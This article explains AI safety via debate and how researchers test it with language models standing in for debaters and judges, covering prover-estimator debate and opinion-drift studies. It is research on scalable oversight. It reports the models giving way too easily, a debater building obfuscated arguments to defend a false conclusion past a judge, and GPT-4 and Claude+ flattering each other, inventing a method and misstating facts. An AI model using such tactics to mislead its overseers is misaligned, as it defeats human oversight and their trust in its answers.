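# Using language models as stand-in debaters to test AI safety via debate: what simulated debates can and cannot show

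## The debate proposal and what stands in for what in its tests

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems whose work people can no longer check on their own. Two copies of a system argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and the verdict is the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It is an approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to get accurate feedback on a strong AI system from a weaker supervisor.

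The proposal is hard to test because it involves a human judge and debaters who are more capable than the judge and have trained at debate for a long time. Hardly any experiment meets all three conditions, so researchers use substitutes. Since about 2023, the debaters have usually been current language models such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, each told to argue one side of a question while another model, often a weaker one, judges. How much researchers can learn about the proposal from these simulated debates depends on what each substitute replaces and how well it does so.

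### The game

Irving and colleagues start by ranking tasks by how hard they are for a person to demonstrate or judge. A system can learn some tasks by imitating a person. Others a person cannot perform but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticism may also be mistaken and need criticism in turn, and debate is the endpoint of this process.

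In a debate, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (what one agent gains the other loses), and each agent maximises its chance of winning. The agents learn by self-play, the method used to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero. One system plays both sides, so as either side improves, the other faces a harder opponent.

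Experiments tend to leave out two features of these rules. First, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Second, no debate needs to take place after training, since the user can ask a question and take the system's opening answer.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a debate can bring a large question within a judge's reach. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Because her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the claim about 12 to 15, which Alice splits into one prime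 in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice says the prime is 15. The judge, who until now has only checked that the parts add up to the whole, finds that 15 is 3 times 5 and gives Bob the win. If Alice had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. A far larger range takes few extra steps, since 2<sup>n</sup> numbers need only n halvings.

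The narrowing is looser in ordinary conversation. A user asks where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob has won on a point the user can look up. Neither debater mentioned beaches or prices, but a strong opponent would have raised them if they were decisive. A single line of argument between two able debaters is therefore some evidence about the arguments they didn't make.

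A false sum in the primes example always has a false part, but there is no such guarantee for the holiday example or for false claims about medicine or policy. Later theorists have worried about obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate.

The formal result in the 2018 paper covers cases of the arithmetic kind. The paper models the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. With H(q) alone, one can supervise only answers that the judge could have worked out. If an agent supplies evidence x for the judge to check, the reachable questions have the form ∃x H(q, x), which is the complexity class NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning Alice has a statement x that survives every reply y from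 Bob. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the reachable questions make up PSPACE, everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A claim about trained debaters

With human judges, the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone). They also hope that self-play will get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

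Debaters reach an equilibrium when they have played until neither can find a better strategy. Two chatbots debating for the first time have not reached one. The honest one may win because its opponent has not discovered which lies work on this judge, or lose because it missed a refutation that a few thousand games would have taught it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their experiments were inference-only, meaning that the models were prompted to debate but never trained on the outcome. The theory gives guarantees only for debaters that have converged in training, and Kenton and colleagues offer their results as a proxy. The score of an untrained debate therefore bears on the central bet only if we assume that training would not change who wins.

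All of this is separate from multi-agent "debate", a collaborative technique in which several models confer to improve their own accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models for this technique in *Learning from Self-Debate*.

### Who plays whom

An experiment can replace the future AI debater, the human debater who has stood in for it, the human judge, and the training process.

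The first experiment used stand-ins for nearly every part of the proposal. Irving and colleagues hid an image of a handwritten digit from the judge. Two players each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest player did not have to commit to a digit. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the actual judge to score them. The game involved no language or people, but the play was probably close to optimal, as the theory requires. Most later simulated debates use real arguments in English, but how close the debaters come to their best play is unknown.

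OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, said that language models were not yet good enough to debate in words, so at first people stood in for the machines. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell proposed debates among three people, two of them playing the machines. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly plays the computer, but dropped the secrecy. They mainly wanted to know whether people are good enough as judges, which could be tested without better models. They pictured debate as an amplifier that would leave a judge above some threshold of ability better informed and magnify the biases of a judge below it. They described this threshold as an intuition, but if it exists, it matters for every experiment with a substitute judge, because a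 model and a person may fall on different sides of it.

Irving and Askell also saw why people might be poor stand-ins for AI debaters. The tests should show whether the winning strategy is honest, but human debaters may lie badly, from distaste or lack of practice, so honesty could win for a reason that would not apply to an AI. In an informal game about a hidden picture of a cat or a dog, a judge could expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. Tests with people could also understate how often honesty wins. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding.

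By 2023 models could barely take part in debates. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) wrote that his group had started with human debaters because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting", and described early work with Anthropic's Claude 2 as both debater and judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters as a proxy for future AI, then replaced them with GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore standing in for people who were themselves standing in for future AI. If it performed poorly, that might mean only that it argued worse than the students it replaced, which would not show how future debaters would perform.

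Models replaced people as judges largely because they cost less and work faster. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million model calls, a scale no panel of people could match. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether models judge as people would by using both human and model judges.

A model judge can also be part of the proposed method rather than a stand-in. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. One could check it by showing the same debates to a person. A general-purpose model that is only prompted to judge has not been trained to match human verdicts, so its errors may be quite different from a person's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton,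 Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider developers who use a previous-generation model to supervise the training of the next. A weaker model is the right kind of judge for that purpose. They also trained their debaters by reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts, whereas most earlier studies had relied on prompts or on best-of-N (sampling N arguments and keeping the one that scores highest).

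| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Training, or what replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | search programs revealing pixels | image classifier | search against the judge itself |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | people, then GPT-4 | people | practice with feedback for people, a prompt for GPT-4 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini Pro 1.5 in the main tests | four models, from much weaker to equal | best of 4 samples |
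| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | people and weaker models | prompts only |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept fixed | reinforcement learning |

### Baselines, gaps and measures

A judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate may have been just as accurate before it, so tests need a baseline. The simplest is direct answering, in which the judge answers without hearing any argument. Carro and colleagues instead make the comparison within a single session, in which each judge picks an answer, reads the debate and picks again.

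Michael and colleagues introduced a second baseline, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the answer, which is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's ratings, for situations where the raters cannot tell true outputs from ones that only sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

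Consultancy is probably too easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede in the 2024 study. A judge who believes everything the adviser says will score 50%, because the experimenters had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so the same credulous judge does as well as the adviser. In the 2024 study that would have meant 84% on text questions with no hidden passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline for this reason. High scores in open consultancy can still mislead, because a credulous judge also approves all the adviser's mistakes, and training would reward the adviser for them.

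Testing debate as a form of oversight also requires debaters with some advantage over the judge. The 2018 paper proposed using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better, and its hidden-digit experiment was the first case. This information asymmetry is easy to create by having the debaters read a story or an article and showing the judge only the excerpts they quote. It works even when debaters and judge are equally clever, but it may test the wrong skill. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from debaters retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

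With a capability gap, the debaters and judge have the same material, but the debaters are more capable. This is closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI, but the gap is harder to confirm. Carro and colleagues infer it from general benchmark rankings, which they admit are a limited measure. Elasky and colleagues compare how many problems each model solves alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, their debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%, and their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In the 2026 training study, the debaters started out slightly worse at the mathematics than their judge and overtook it during training.

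Researchers measure success in two ways. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right. Proposer accuracy applies to debates in which one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, assesses or attacks it. It is how often the proposer's answer is right, whatever the judge says. Users of a finished system would see only the opening answer, so proposer accuracy after training is closer to what the debate proposal is meant to achieve. Judge accuracy reflects the quality of the reward during training.

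A judge can score well without helping the proposer improve. If a proposer is right on 75 problems out of 100 and the judge accepts every answer, the judge scores 75%, but its verdicts carry no information the proposer could learn from. Elasky and colleagues guard against this with macro-F1, which weighs the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally and would give this judge 0.43. A plain inference-only debate cannot raise the accuracy of the proposer's opening answer, because the proposer gives it before anyone argues and learns nothing from the verdict. To see whether debate makes that answer better, researchers have to select among many answers or train the proposer.

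## GPT-4 and Claude discuss the proposal, and models play political opponents

On 1 April 2023, GPT-4 and Claude+, a version of Anthropic's chatbot, took opposite sides in a discussion of AI safety via debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *[New LW Feature] "Debates"*, Ruby (2023), a member of the forum's team, introduced a tool for written debates on the site and tried it out by moderating this one. The discussion had no baseline, no scoring and no correct answer to find.

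Within minutes, Claude+ had largely adopted its opponent's view. This is a problem for any simulated debate, because a debater that stops defending its side no longer tests the other side. Controlled studies have since found similar drift in models that play partisans or replay real people's discussions, though the amount varies a lot between models.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Ruby asked for a "casual chat", as if between friends or research colleagues, in single paragraphs and without pleasantries. The moderator assigned Claude+ the view that debate was promising and GPT-4 a more pessimistic view. Claude+ opened by arguing that two AIs on opposite sides could bring up considerations a human judge would miss, but added that judges might struggle to follow if the debaters had vastly different capacities or goals.

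GPT-4 replied that capable debaters could exploit human biases and win with persuasive but misleading arguments, and that manipulation would be harder to spot on complex topics. Claude+ called this a fair point, but said that every method that relies on human oversight has this risk, and that in a debate an opponent can at least expose the manipulation. GPT-4 agreed, but repeated that human judges could offer only limited protection against superintelligent systems.

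Claude+ then conceded in its third statement, four minutes after its first, calling it "hubris to believe human judges alone can effectively oversee advanced AI". It suggested supplementing debate with other methods such as Constitutional AI, and told GPT-4 that its arguments were "very persuasive".

GPT-4 had said that the debaters' incentives should favour human values "rather than merely winning the argument". Claude+ could have given a better reply by pointing out that the proposal rewards debaters for winning, in the hope that honest arguments win. Neither model mentioned self-play or the complexity theory behind the 2018 paper, though a reader later asked in the comments where the safety guarantees come from if people can't follow such a complex protocol.

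Half a day later Ruby returned and called it "kind of suspicious" that Claude+ had changed its view so quickly after being told to be optimistic. Ruby also asked whether Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model partly on AI feedback that follows a written list of principles, was basically the AI supervising itself. Claude+ denied it and described a model that consults its constitution whenever a user sends a prompt, then explains how its answer complies. That description is wrong, because the principles are used during training. Claude+ also listed five principles as its own constitution, including learning continuously, which chatbots of that time did not do after release.

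The second round, on the merits of Constitutional AI, was closer to a contest. Ruby told the models to argue "to the strongest extent possible" and promised to judge which arguments were most persuasive, but never announced a verdict. GPT-4 argued that human values are too varied and changeable to write down, and that designers would overlook loopholes as systems grew more intelligent. Claude+ defended its side better than in the first round. When Ruby pressed it for its strongest argument, it wrote that people and AI would keep improving the constitution together "using Cognitive Constitutional Zero-Shot Reasoning", a method it appears to have invented. GPT-4 replied within a minute and did not question the method. An opponent trained to win would presumably have learned to challenge an invented method.

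Ruby then asked Claude+ for a loophole in its constitution. Claude+ suggested that words like "privacy" were vague enough to justify surveillance. GPT-4 replied that a less cooperative system could hide the loopholes it found. A reader objected that this missed the point, because the constitution is a source of training updates and doesn't have to be free of loopholes. GPT-4 called this a valid point but restated its concern. When the reader pressed further in the comments, GPT-4 apologised and conceded that it might have overemphasised exploitability.

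The session ended in jokes, including a sea shanty and marriage vows, but the models showed the same habits. In a story about an AI that turns the world into a pineapple plantation, Ruby told Claude+ that it knew GPT-4's proposed safeguards would fail, and Claude+ answered "You're right". When the models later exchanged "kisses" in binary code, GPT-4 said it was returning the same sequence of digits but sent a different one.

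Because of the date, some readers couldn't tell whether the feature was real. One found the exchange more informative than expected, and another thought the two models were "colluding to manipulate human readers". But even in 2023 models did not always converge. A third reader had tried a couple of other debates with GPT-4, and both ended in a stalemate, with each side acknowledging the other's point and restating its own.

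### What the transcript is evidence of

Several readers wanted to call the feature "dialogue" instead of "debate", and "dialogue" fits this exchange better. The models discussed whether a research programme is promising, a question with no known answer. Ruby did not score the exchange, and neither model had anything to gain by winning. Colleagues in a casual chat are also expected to concede good points. Claude+'s change of mind is therefore almost no evidence about whether debate would work.

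It also doesn't add much weight to GPT-4's objections. Irving and Askell had discussed biased judges four years earlier, so GPT-4 may have been repeating what people had written. Readers could still have learned something from a clear restatement, but they would have had to check the arguments themselves.

The transcript is better evidence of how these two models behaved. They were quick to agree, made things up fluently and let each other's mistakes pass. But it is one conversation, and several explanations fit Claude+'s concession. GPT-4's arguments may have been good. Claude+ may have tended to agree with whoever spoke last. Or "promising but limited" may have been its default view, the one it would have given without instructions, and it may have gone back to that view after a few turns. Distinguishing these explanations requires many conversations and a measure of the default view.

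### Partisans who drift towards the model's default

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They gave another agent only the instruction "You are an American" and treated its answers as the model's default view. The main results come from GPT-3.5. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

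The agents spoke in turn. Before the debate and after each full round, every agent rated from 0 to 10 how serious a problem the topic was. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation, and no agent saw its own earlier ratings or anyone else's. They also switched off random sampling for the survey questions, so changes in the ratings should reflect what the agents had written and read in the debate. They ran each set-up 40 times with different characters and averaged the scores.

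The default agent hardly moved, while the partisans moved towards it, most of all in the first round. On three of the four topics the default leaned Democratic, and the Republicans shifted a lot on those topics. On illegal immigration it had no clear lean, and both sides moved towards the middle.

People who disagree may also end up somewhere in between, so this result alone doesn't show that the model's default is responsible. But the partisans drifted the same way without the default agent. The stronger evidence is that two simulated Republicans both became more moderate when they talked to each other, and pairs of Democrats also drifted towards the default. People tend to do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing policy with their own side.

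To test the cause, the researchers changed the default. They had a partisan agent answer 100 general political questions 20 times each, then trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers, which took under ten minutes on a single graphics card. They then reran the debates with the original life stories. After training on Republican answers, all the agents, including the Democrats, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. More extensive training moved the default further. In the racism debates, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 5.1 with the lightest training and to 1.9 with the heaviest. The heaviest training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.0% to 48.6%.

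This is good evidence that a model's own leanings affect how it plays an assigned character, but weaker evidence that those leanings cause the drift during a conversation, because the training altered every agent from its first word. The ratings are also self-reports, which Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge may not match how the agents behave in conversation. An agent could lower its rating and still argue its side well.

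If debaters do drift in this way, tests of AI safety via debate will be biased. When the model knows the right answer, the debater assigned the wrong one will tend to argue less forcefully, so the honest debater will win more often than it would against a determined liar. Irving and Askell expected the same bias from human debaters who lie badly. When the model's default answer is wrong, drift will help the debater defending that answer.

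### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still drift. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents, all played by the same model, discuss subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. After every round the agents filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers converted the answers into a position between −1 (against subsidies) and +1 (for).

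In one set of runs, all ten agents played strongly committed characters, split between the two sides. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side in all five models tested. With discussion, the agents stayed in two separate camps with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, partly did with Claude Sonnet 5, and did not with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the side they started on. The standard deviation of final opinions was 0.18 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.75 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of the five, so newer models are not necessarily steadier.

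Another set of runs used a mixed panel with a smaller initial spread of 0.47. The Claude Opus 5 agents converged at least as much without discussion (to 0.14) as with it (to 0.16). In the runs without discussion, they only answered the questionnaire repeatedly with their own earlier answers in view. Some of what looks like persuasion may therefore be a model returning to its default. The study covers only two economic policy issues, with three to five runs per condition, but the models ranked in much the same order on both issues.

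### Do people converge as much?

If people gave way as readily as models do, the models' drift would be an accurate imitation of them. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared people with models. They recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing contested topics in a series of one-to-one chats. They then had seven models replay the discussions, with each agent starting from a real participant's demographic profile, opening opinion and first post.

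The participants' private opinions ended up only slightly closer together, with the spread on a six-point scale falling by 0.10. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B played the same people, the spread fell by 0.34. The model reacted too strongly to its current partner's opinion. One participant distrusted mainstream news organisations throughout, but the model playing that person finished at the opposite end of the scale. GPT-4o mini agents converged about twice as much when their opening opinion and first post were deleted from their memory, so part of the problem may be that agents forget their initial opinions.

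Models also readily changed their views or agreed in experiments that put them in conversation with people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), talking to a chatbot shifted people's opinions by 0.12 points more than reading static statements did, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the chatbot's stance shifted by 1.2 points. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review of multi-agent simulations, describes a consensus game in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 agents changed their views more often than the human players and were less persuasive. In the group discussions in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants expected opposition from the model peers but complained that the models agreed with everything, whatever their assigned character.

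When models discuss contested opinions, we can't tell whether they are converging on the truth. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) therefore used a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The correct answer is the vowel and the odd number. Shao took 100 recorded human groups and gave each participant's initial answer to a separate agent.

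Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of groups of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents usually agreed on the right answer, but the puzzle is famous, so they may have already known it. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning agents' groups still reached full agreement, and 74.0% of all their groups agreed on a wrong answer.

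Agents in the two modes seem to have converged for different reasons. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle, agreement in chat mode fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so those agents had been influencing each other. In reasoning mode, agreement was still 91.0% with the messages hidden. Most of those agents had apparently dropped their assigned belief and solved the puzzle themselves. A simulated debate with such agents would appear to show persuasion even though hardly any had taken place.

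Telling agents to stay in role helped somewhat, lowering agreement in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%, but reminding them of their starting belief on every turn brought no further improvement. Shao also found the opposite error in a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, where the agents held their opinions more stubbornly than the students had. That comparison covered only five groups and 20 students, so it is at most a hint that over-agreement depends on the task.

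### The case for using models anyway

Simulated discussions are cheap, and they also allow experiments that are impossible with people. For example, Taubenfeld and colleagues could rerun a debate with the same characters after changing only the model's underlying views.

Models also do better when they start from real data. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on topics such as universal basic income before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's second answer. When they were given the person's first answer, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction. They still predicted too many neutral answers, and the changes they predicted were more frequent but smaller than the real ones.

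Without the first answer, the predictions failed because the models could not work out people's starting views from demographic and personality profiles alone. Pohl and colleagues point out that this is a serious problem for longer simulations, in which each round supplies the starting views for the next. Small errors can build up until the models no longer work from realistic opinions, a process the researchers call "simulation drift".

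Training can reduce the errors. After Chuang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the human conversations, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.06 instead of 0.34, much closer to the human drop of 0.10. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) similarly trains agents on the manifestos of Flemish parties to simulate coalition talks, because prompted personas are too unstable to keep to a party's positions.

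For AI safety via debate, it matters which role the model fills. The debaters in the proposal are AI systems, so a model in that role must defend its side as hard as a trained debater would, but it doesn't have to argue or change its mind like a person. A model that gives way after three turns is a poor stand-in. A model that replaces a human judge, however, should respond to arguments as people do. The findings of Pohl and colleagues are discouraging here, because their models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Model judges on a panel may also conform to one another.

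The discussion studies probably overstate how much drift to expect in a well-run simulated debate. Their agents had nothing to gain by winning. Experimenters who test debate normally tell each model which answer to defend, and training on the judge's verdict would penalise needless concessions. But Shao's results suggest that instructions alone won't always prevent drift. Researchers can check for it by counting how often each debater concedes, separately for those defending true and false answers. If debaters on the false side concede much more often, some of honesty's apparent advantage comes from opponents who stopped defending their answer. Researchers should also look for a more abrupt failure. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes a model abandoning its assigned role after a fact check.

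## Human debaters, and GPT-4 in their place

Before language models could argue one side of a debate, researchers studied debate with people in every role. These human debates produced one of the most serious objections to using debate for AI safety, and later the first sign that debate can help a judge on a realistic task. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they no longer found this benefit. AI systems have since become more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in one-to-one text chats, which changes how much we can conclude from that failure.

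### The obfuscated argument

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems that are simple to state but counterintuitive, with one debater defending a wrong answer. They wanted judges who reasoned well but couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they accepted only people who passed a short critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

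The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could use a vague word early on and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which meaning helped. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. In this one respect a language model would have been a better stand-in than a human, because nobody can save a copy of a person. The researchers instead used a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

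The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false conclusion, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that Alice has made a mistake, but he can only guess where. Alice can defend each claim by splitting it in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 claims, exactly one of which is false, so each is 99.2% likely to be true.

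If Bob must choose one claim for the judge to check, he will pick a true one 127 times out of 128. He can insist there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument with 128 true steps. A judge who checks a few steps will see almost the same thing in both cases. Judges will therefore accept false arguments or reject true ones, depending on whether they trust long arguments.

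In the prime-counting game, Bob could always find the false count because he could count the primes in any range himself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game in which he can't. Alice and Bob discuss a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Both can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals and says that no interval contains an actual factor. To find her false statement, Bob would have to factor the number. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty only because its debaters have unlimited computing power.

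Bob also can't solve this problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a human could check is too long to produce. Debate was attractive because it was supposed to require exploring only a small part of that long version.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to be suspicious of the factoring argument. Their physics examples were harder to tell from honest arguments, and they believed they could construct one for every problem they had been studying. But the project was small, its questions were deliberately tricky, and the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

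### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in reply no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues within that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge directly. Along the way, if Bob's estimates for the subclaims don't fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support, and if Alice predicted the direction of the error, she earns a reward and Bob loses the same amount.

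Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one step is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Together, these estimates still imply that the conclusion is false. Alice has to pick a step, and it will probably be a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw that she can't locate either.

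But a dishonest Bob could use the same method against a true argument by casting a little doubt on many sound steps. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest prover has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail before the majority was lost. For a proof that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, because a one-in-ten risk at each step can add up to certain failure.

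Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, he would need on the order of q<sup>d</sup> debates to catch one flaw, where q is the number of subclaims per round and d is the number of rounds. With prover-estimator debate, the number grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>. For ten subclaims, three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 64 debates instead of 1,000.

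The prover must also know the answers to her own subclaims. If she has no stable argument with subclaims she can answer, the protocol rejects her conclusion even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. But this rule would exclude many exact chains of reasoning, so they suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts.

An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects. The theorem proves only that a good estimator exists and does not need much more computation than the prover. The proof constructs this estimator using the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

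### Could simulated debates have exposed the problem?

In 2020, language models almost certainly couldn't have replaced human debaters in tests of obfuscated arguments. These tests need a debater who can make every step plausible to an expert, and an opponent who knows enough to be sure that the conclusion is wrong. A weak opponent will miss flaws that a competent one would have found, so when the honest side loses, the result doesn't show whether the argument was hard or the debater was bad. Even in 2023, GPT-4 didn't challenge a reasoning method that Claude+ had invented. When people who know some physics search an argument and can't find the flaw, that is better evidence that the flaw is hard to find.

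Models have become much better since then, but there still appears to be no clear case of an obfuscated argument in a simulated debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still cite only the human debates of 2020 as evidence that the problem arises in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the problem as an area of active research.

The usual test questions may be part of the reason. One well-chosen quotation often settles a question about a short story, so neither side needs a long chain of steps. Michael and colleagues also did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their human debates about stories. A proper test would need questions that both debaters can answer by a shortcut the judge can't follow, such as the fast test for primes. Researchers could then record how often the honest debater, who is certain the conclusion is false, can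 identify the flawed step.

### Human-written arguments that did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether hearing both sides helps a judge at all. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argue for one of two answers to a question about each. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, right or wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story.

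The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the full story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the excerpts but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed to help because of the format, in which neither writer responded to the other.

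The same researchers then added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers wrote the rebuttals to the existing arguments, and 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was significant.

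People wrote all the arguments in both studies, so weak language models can't explain these results. (Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* attributes the arguments in a 2022 null result of this kind to language models, which is not true of either study.) The results are evidence against the idea that two opposing arguments are useful in themselves. They are weaker evidence against the debate proposal, in which debaters keep answering each other and the judge can't look up the answer.

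### The same task with people and with GPT-4

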